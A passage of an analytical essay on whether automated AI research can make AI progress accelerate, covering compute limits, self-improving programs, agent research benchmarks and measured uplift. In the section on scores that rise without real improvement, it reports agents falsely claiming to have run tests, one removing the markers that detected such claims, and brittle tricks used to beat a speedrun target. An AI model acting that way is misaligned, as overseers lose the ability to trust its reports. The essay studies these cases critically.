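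Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. You's estimate for the same year implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute outside its final training runs as in them. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a constant ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu concede that the estimate based on that number "could be badly wrong". The other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, and the lower value would make labour and compute complements.

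Whether AI research accelerates probably depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases. If a company could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand of them with the same computing power. A single improvement of this kind would make research faster without changing whether it accelerates. But if AI kept getting better at extrapolating, researchers could keep running more useful experiments on the same chips.

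AI systems that do research also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think running AI for research probably still costs little compared with staff and experiments. If that cost keeps growing, companies will have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

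### Improvements that need larger training runs

Some of the most important improvements help much more at large scale, so small experiments are a poor guide to them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and those that helped equally at every scale reduced it by less than a factor of ten in total.

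The transformer's advantage grew with the level of performance. An LSTM, an older type of language model, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

When Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the large training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Switching to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and balancing model size and training data better contributed a further factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on scale. In a very small training run, all the progress of the period might bring only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

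These figures are long extrapolations, because the largest transformer in the scaling tests had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The study also stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover the reasoning models that followed.

If algorithms mostly help at large scale, a software loop could run out when training compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme equation, in which *T* is training compute and "min" means the smaller of the two numbers:

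> capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is 100. Improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving them further, to 1,000, adds nothing, because the better algorithms need larger training runs than the company's compute allows. If the company then doubles its compute, capability quadruples to 40,000. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips could therefore produce excellent algorithms that nobody could use yet.

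But perhaps companies found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Their compute was growing several-fold a year, so they had little reason to try to get more out of a fixed amount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with fixed compute might look for algorithms that make small training runs more useful, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical data can't show how much they would find, because leading companies have never had to work with fixed compute for long.

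### Data and training time

Training data could run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Human experts may also struggle to demonstrate good work to a model that is better than they are.

Practice tasks with checkable answers avoid part of this problem, and AI research is unusually well suited to them because an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether it is faster. In biology, a model may have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data might therefore slow biology much more than AI research.

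Researchers also disagree about how much improvements in algorithms can help. Beren Millidge, as Cunningham and colleagues note, argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Better filtering of internet text probably gives a one-time gain, whereas AI could keep helping to design new practice tasks. Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI argue that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data. If so, data is less likely to become a bottleneck.

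Long training runs would limit the pace even with plenty of data and ideas. A company could shorten its runs, but a one-month run uses only a third as much compute as a three-month run on the same chips. To get an equally capable model, the company would need algorithms three times as efficient, which is about a year's progress at the commonly estimated rate. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much shorter runs, or post-training an existing model instead, could ease this limit.

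### Acceleration in only part of the work

These limits won't affect every kind of work equally. Some abilities may improve much faster than others, and AI may speed up only some parts of research.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that the software loop needs from the "broad" ones that matter for the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities could include much of coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

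Suppose the elasticities in the software loop add up to 1.1, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Better algorithms also improve AI's broad capabilities, but this effect weakens by 0.2% for every 1% rise in efficiency. For broad capabilities, Cunningham and colleagues would therefore subtract 0.2 from 1.1, which gives 0.9. That is below the threshold of 1, so broad capabilities improve more and more slowly even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

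This gap might not last. An AI working only to score well on a benchmark could, for instance, discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with many kinds of work where data is scarce.

Growth spurts, like the one at the laboratory called Spurting, are a different kind of partial acceleration. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and no further progress on that part could more than double the efficiency of the whole. The part that AI improves may also have little room for improvement. If software already uses half of what a chip can do, better software can at most double what the chip does.

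Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to test, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model design takes far more. If the work that takes more resources to test falls behind, progress can't speed up further until AI can help with that work too.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model, published in 2026, describes another way for a spurt to end. The apples are improvements to algorithms, and AI can pick them only up to a certain height. Large numbers of agents soon pick all the apples they can reach, and adding more agents then achieves very little.

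METR saw a similar pattern when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Returns to human work fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, and a more capable model might find improvements that this one couldn't. Progress could then come in bursts after each new model, and the size of each burst would depend on how much more capable the new model was than the last.

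### Loops through chips, revenue and data

In each of these cases, the company had to work with a fixed stock of chips. Better AI can also earn money to buy more chips, help design better ones, and bring in data from its users.

Tom Davidson built an early model of this process in 2023. He measured progress in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including research on both chips and software, and investors spend more on AI. The loop can therefore reduce a shortage of chips, though this takes time.

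Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own.

| Loop | Chance that it is enough alone |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 50% |
| Better chip technology | About 65% |
| Producing more chips | About 80% |

The slowest loop to get going is the most likely to sustain acceleration, because building a second copy of a factory doesn't require a new discovery. The estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't show how long the acceleration would take to become noticeable.

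Loops that are too weak to keep going alone can also be strong enough together. In the earlier example of a software loop that faded, 1% more efficiency made AI 0.5% more capable, 1% more capability brought 1.2% more improvements, and earlier discoveries had a direct effect of 0.2.

Now suppose that making AI 1% more capable also raises the company's revenue by 0.3%, and that the company spends the extra revenue on compute and data. One per cent more training compute makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more data makes it 0.1% more capable. One per cent more compute for experiments and AI researchers brings 0.8% more improvements. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' condition to these numbers.

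| Feedback | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms make AI better at research | 0.5 × 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.2) | 0.75 |
| Revenue pays for training compute and data | 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.1) | 0.18 |
| Revenue pays for research compute | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.2) | 0.15 |
| All three together | | 1.08 |

The total is above 1, so progress accelerates, but the software loop would fade without the money. Even without better algorithms, revenue spent only on training compute and data could sustain acceleration, but it would have to rise by about 1.7% for every 1% gain in capability.

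*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the general theory behind this condition. In its model, a discovery in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI assumes that AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other fields. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, although a minimum generation time would prevent that.

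A result that needs only 5% automation outside software seems to conflict with Aghion, Jones and Jones's emphasis on full automation. But Davidson and colleagues found that growth can be explosive even while there are tasks AI can't do, as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli reached a similar conclusion about the human share of AI research. Both results depend on automation continuing quickly, and tasks that AI could never learn would still limit growth eventually.

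### Power, capital and local opposition

The economic loops need electricity and places to build, and some communities don't want data centres. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion in total. Developers may be able to build elsewhere, so the cancellations probably reduce the total supply of compute by less than the cancelled projects would have provided, but moving a project takes time.

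Money is also limited. If spending on AI started at 1% of a country's economic output and doubled every year, it would exceed today's entire output within seven years. The doubling could continue for longer only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this danger "running out of GDP". Investors, who fund most of the spending now, could stop paying much earlier.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. Halving the growth rate of compute in their model also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon.

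They then used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI would be able to do month-long tasks half of the time by 2033, instead of by 2029 on the earlier trend. It would be able to do them 80% of the time seven years later than on the earlier trend.

To test part of the forecasting model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes from the same families, which used the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate, as the forecasting model requires. But the comparison doesn't test whether extra AI researchers could make up for missing chips, because the forecast assumes they can't.

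If that assumption is wrong and σ is well above 1, AI researchers could keep improving software on the chips companies already have. Cancelling a data centre would then mainly delay the economic loops. If σ is close to zero, the cancellation would also delay the software loop, because more and more AI researchers would be waiting to run their experiments.

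## How well does AI now do AI research by itself?

How much AI systems could improve software without more chips also depends on how good they are at research. AI agents can now do most of the engineering in a research project, and they are often better than people at raising a score that a computer can check quickly. They are much worse at deciding what to try and when to give up on an idea.

### Programs that improve their own code

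In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program called a Gödel machine, which could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. Before making a change, it would have to prove that the change would serve its goal better than continuing to search for other changes. This requirement prevents harmful changes if the machine's assumptions about the world are correct. But nearly everything an AI company would want to try would fail it, because nobody can prove in advance that a new training method will make a language model better at writing code.

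Later programs replaced the proof with a test. The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues built in 2023, starts with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs. It then runs this program on the program's own code and keeps the version that scores best on a set of test problems.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) does something similar with a whole coding agent. It keeps an archive of many versions, including mediocre ones, because a change that doesn't help at first may make a better one possible later. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to any program that a computer can score, then builds new versions from the best ones.

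| Program | What it can change | What stays fixed | Gain | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its code | Nothing, if it can prove that a change helps | None measured | Useful proofs are out of reach |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The program that asks for improvements | The language model and the scoring | Improved with GPT-4, got worse with GPT-3.5 | Tested for only a few rounds |
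| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | The language model, the tests and part of the search | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs | After 80 rounds, about level with the best open agents of the time |
| AlphaEvolve | The program it is working on | The language models and the scoring | Cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1% | Each new Gemini takes months |

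The last three programs can't retrain their own language models during a run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues also note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process never change. Anthropic reports that AI models have since reached the top of SWE-bench. This is probably mainly because companies trained better models, which fits Ord's expectation that an agent soon runs out of gains if it redesigns only its scaffold.

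AlphaEvolve helped train the models it runs on, so it completed one turn of the feedback loop, but the gain was small. A company that cut training time by 1% every three months would need about 17 years to halve it.

### Agents that train other models

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy released Autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the result is better. He reported that the agent found around 20 improvements in about 700 experiments over two days. Together, the improvements cut the time needed to train a larger model by 11%.

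Five-minute experiments are short enough to repeat when a result is unclear. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a model with 30 billion parameters, where each trial took hours or days. People prepared the training code and the tests, and the agents always started from the same checked copy. In each of four rounds, one agent ran the standard recipe for comparison while seven others tried different changes to the data or the training. Another agent then read the results and planned the next round.

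The resulting model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard of a reasoning contest, ranking eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

In the later rounds, the agents raised their internal test score to record highs, partly by improving the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The planning agent responded by looking for changes that would raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery rather than mere optimisation, but people had made an important part of the judgement in advance. The fixed instructions already told the agent to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to treat a gap between them as a warning.

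Human advice also helps agents that train small models. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, gave agents ten hours and one chip to improve each of four models. Adding tools and written procedures based on human experience raised the average score of one agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 12.13 to 19.58. *EvoTrainer* (2026) lets agents revise the tools they use to diagnose a training run. It beat a human-designed training method by 4.39 points on a software task.

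In all of these experiments, the agents were improving a different model, so their success did not make them better researchers for the next round.

### How much can an agent improve with $10,000?

A test on NanoGPT, the small language model from the last section, produced a much smaller gain than the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's training-code test.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) used the contest to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

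METR first estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two of the main contributors and asking an AI model how much work each record took. A 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of labour, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a training-speed record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The two best models made training 1% to 1.5% faster, whereas $10,000 of human labour would be expected to make it about 4% faster. Their expenditure horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

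| Model | Speed-up after retesting | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 per 1% | Horizon at $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The true human cost is probably above $2,500, because METR's estimate leaves out chips and most of the earlier research that contributors drew on. The comparison may therefore make the agents look worse than they are. The agents also ran experiments wastefully, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have increased the largest speed-up much, because the agents had largely run out of good ideas.

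The gap between 52 times and 1.5% is probably due more to the starting code than to the models. Anthropic's code left a lot of room for improvement. NanoGPT's contributors had made training more than 30 times faster before METR's agents began, so the easy gains were gone. The NanoGPT result is more relevant to the software loop, because AI companies have also spent years improving their training code.

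Other results are more favourable to agents. An earlier note by METR (2026) counted four recent speedrun records credited to AI agents by April. The company Prime Intellect reported that agents using a large automated search beat its human baseline on the speedrun, in an experiment that Kirgis and colleagues list. METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

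### Choosing what to try next

AI agents can now repeat someone else's study with little help, though choosing what to study is a different skill. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems' success rate on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview.

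The researcher had gone wrong in these moments. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models had the better suggestion only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong in one decision out of four, a model with these two success rates would have the better suggestion 31% of the time. At that rate, it would be useful for a second opinion but would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

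Claude did much better on an open problem that came with a score. Anthropic asked a group of agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

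Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 without giving them a score to work toward. They gave the agents the central research questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when data in a table differs from what a model was trained on. The agents had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for chips. The original authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

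The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But the authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but dropped them after small, weak tests. In one project, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

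The agents could ask AI reviewers to read their drafts, but this didn't solve the problem. The reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but they listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. The agents made their claims more cautious instead of redesigning the experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

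Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and found nearly all of the same problems. They plan to test newer models too.

Developers submitted three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Acceptance by reviewers who don't know the author is not necessarily better evidence, though, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and peer review depends partly on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

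### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

AI companies can also observe how agents perform on the work their researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, for both shorter and longer tasks. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

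In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the writer Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same data. He reads the data as showing that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes.

Naam and OpenAI could both be right. If success on two-hour tasks rose from 40% to 60%, agents would have become much more useful, but their 80% time horizon would not have changed. OpenAI's success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Open-ended research probably produces more of these than routine coding does, so the rates may reflect the easier part of the work.

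Clark (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research* that much of a researcher's job consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that agents can now do these tasks. But if a project needs 20 tasks in a row and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, only about 1% of projects will go through without an error. An agent can do far better if it notices its own errors or a person checks its work.

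Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### Why a quick score helps so much

An AI agent that can score its attempts quickly can make up for poor judgement by making many of them and keeping the best. In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on research-engineering tasks. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the starting code, but the agents submitted new ones over ten times as fast as the experts did. On one task, two models each found a solution that beat those of all nine experts.

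Models can also learn from such scores in training, but no automatic test can measure whether a research question was worth asking. That may take months to become clear, and by then it is hard to tell which decision led to the result.

Large training runs fall in between. They produce a score, but they are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Agents therefore need some of the judgement that open-ended research requires, because they have to choose a few promising experiments and decide whether a small improvement is real.

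Researchers disagree about how much this weakness matters. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with people scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could do most of the work even if people kept choosing the direction. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

The weakness may also be temporary. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but have since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He thinks persistence helps in both fields and that both have many easy discoveries left.

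But a mathematician can check a finished proof without running an experiment, and software can check some proofs automatically. Testing an idea for training a frontier model, by contrast, may be very expensive. The forum post *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* similarly argues that, for abilities outside AI research, automated researchers can't score a model's success at a task they don't yet understand themselves.

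### When the score rises but the system doesn't improve

Relying on a score also makes self-improvement look stronger than it is, sometimes through chance alone. Suppose an agent tries 650 versions of some code, about as many as GPT-5.5 produced in METR's test. None is faster than the original, but random variation typically shifts each measurement by 0.3%. The best version will then look about 0.9% faster. After ten such rounds, each starting from the previous round's best version, the agent will report a total gain of about 9% without having improved anything.

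METR ran each promising version at least 40 more times to check whether the improvement was real, and found that the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was only noise.

Other gains improve the test result but are useless elsewhere. Opus 4.8 stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target score. GPT-5.5 skipped part of the training once the model was close to the target. The speedrun's maintainer judged both tricks too brittle to accept. He would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. He described most of what the agents did as "fiddling with knobs".

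An agent can also interfere with the test itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers noticed that some agents falsely claimed to have run tests, so they asked the system to fix this. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect false claims. If a self-improving system keeps such a version, the versions built from it will inherit the trick.

AI agents don't always cheat. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their two projects, though their agents had no single score to raise. The agents often abandoned impressive claims that their own experiments didn't support.

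The best protection is a final test that the agents can't see or learn from. Shi and colleagues' system checked the public leaderboard after every round, so even its score of 0.86 is not fully independent evidence. *Athanor* (2026), a system published in October for agents that run long post-training projects, criticises earlier work for not keeping such a test sealed. Even a sealed test becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use its results to choose between versions, because they start to select for luck as well as quality.

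## How much is AI speeding up AI development today?

AI can speed up researchers even if it can't choose good research questions itself. The size of the speedup is hard to establish, partly because people treat four different measures as interchangeable.

| Measure | Example of a claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | AI writes 80% of a company's new code | Whether the company gets more done than before |
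| Output per person | Engineers produce eight times as much code | Whether the extra code is worth having |
| Research progress | Algorithmic efficiency grows twice as fast | Whether the cause was AI, or more staff and chips |
| Growth in capability | New models improve faster on a set of tests | Whether the cause was better algorithms or larger training runs |

Suppose researchers at a company spend a fifth of their time writing code, and AI starts writing 100% of it. Each researcher then gets only 25% more done. They have to wait for chips to test some of their extra ideas, so research progress speeds up by 10%. If better algorithms provide half of each new model's improvement and larger training runs provide the rest, capability grows just 5% faster.

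*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated research in practice. It proposes tracking additional measures, such as how researchers divide their time.

### Experiments with programmers

Uplift is how many times as much work people get done with AI as without it. The most reliable way to measure it is to choose at random which people use AI, or which tasks they use it for.

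*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on 246 tasks. The programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Most used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Because the programmers defined each task before the draw, AI couldn't make them look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

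Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The setting was difficult for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards, and the programmers already knew them very well. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The slowdown may therefore not apply to other work, but the trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

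METR, which ran the trial, started a larger one in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten programmers from the original trial took part again, and they needed 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits needed 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a slowdown.

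By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in METR's study, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

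METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and people. It raises the overall estimate from 6% to about 20%, using assumptions chosen to lean towards a large effect.

Neither trial covers the models of 2026 or the work of researchers at AI companies. This kind of trial also gets harder to run as AI gets more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

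### What people say about their own work

Surveys can cover more people and newer models, but they measure what people believe. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked about speed and value separately. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the project didn't need one.

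The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. In one version of the value question, respondents estimated how long they would have needed without AI to do work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

AI can do a task much faster than a person without adding value in proportion. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

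METR has several reasons to suspect that even the answers about value are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

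Programmers in the 2025 trial thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, so the programmers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, a reported gain of 2 times would really be about 1.3 times, and a reported gain of 1.4 times would be no gain at all. People's estimates may be more accurate with better tools, or less accurate. METR knows of no other study that has compared beliefs and measurements for the same people.

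Anthropic's staff give the highest estimate. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Limiting the question to those projects excludes some of the low-value extra work, but the answers still measure output rather than value. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings.

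Anthropic's surveys about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey it cited was little evidence of the level of risk, because of the survey's sample size, its framing and people's poor record on such questions. The later poll was much larger, but that doesn't make it more accurate if most respondents make the same mistake.

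### What the companies count

AI companies also publish figures from their own records, which don't rely on anyone's memory but depend heavily on definitions.

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code that staff merged into its main codebase in May 2026. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. A share this high can't rise much further, even if AI's output keeps growing. For example, if Claude went from writing four lines for each line it didn't write to writing nine, its share would rise only from 80% to 90%.

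The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity rather than quality. Code volume has also risen sharply elsewhere. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about a billion changes in 2025, and by mid-2026 was recording them at a rate of about 14 billion a year. The amount of useful software probably grew far less.

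When coding gets faster, other parts of the work start to cause delays. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck and that its staff now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company built it from internal work records, including messages on Slack. It rates each kind of work on a scale developed by Epoch AI:

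- At level 0, AI isn't involved.
- At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction.
- At level 4, AI "leads", which means that it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.
- At level 5, AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without anyone's involvement.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached level 5 in any area. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. That includes the 26% Claude led, so Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work without leading it.

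The index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the work gets done. If Claude's 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, staff would get about 1.35 times as much done. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller because supervision takes time and someone may have to redo poor work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is another reason for caution.

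OpenAI's "research intern" milestone describes the tasks that its agents can carry out under direction. It doesn't measure how much those agents speed up the company's research.

Nobody outside these companies has checked any of the figures. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators could start by checking what the index counts as a unit of work, since splitting one large task into ten small ones might change the percentages.

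### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Even a large uplift causes self-sustaining acceleration only if it keeps growing fast enough as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how fast it must grow. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Their condition follows from three steps:

1. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points. This figure comes from the relationship between training compute and the ECI, and assumes that better algorithms help as much as more compute.
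2. If the returns to research effort, *r*, are 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last.
3. For progress to accelerate, a gain of 4.5 points therefore has to more than double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

The 15% and the other rates per point below are continuously compounded. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

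Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised productivity recently. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence of any uplift. If AI had no effect on productivity then and now multiplies it by 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has raised productivity by about 9%.

At that rate, a doubling of efficiency leads to about 48% more research, but the next doubling needs 100% more. If staff and chips stopped growing and λ were 1, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last, even though AI would be making research much faster than it was without AI. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, uplift would have had to rise to almost 12 times.

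### What would change the answer?

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column is the strength of the feedback, and progress accelerates when it is above 1.

| Assumption | Gain per ECI point | Gain needed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Uplift is really 2 times | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
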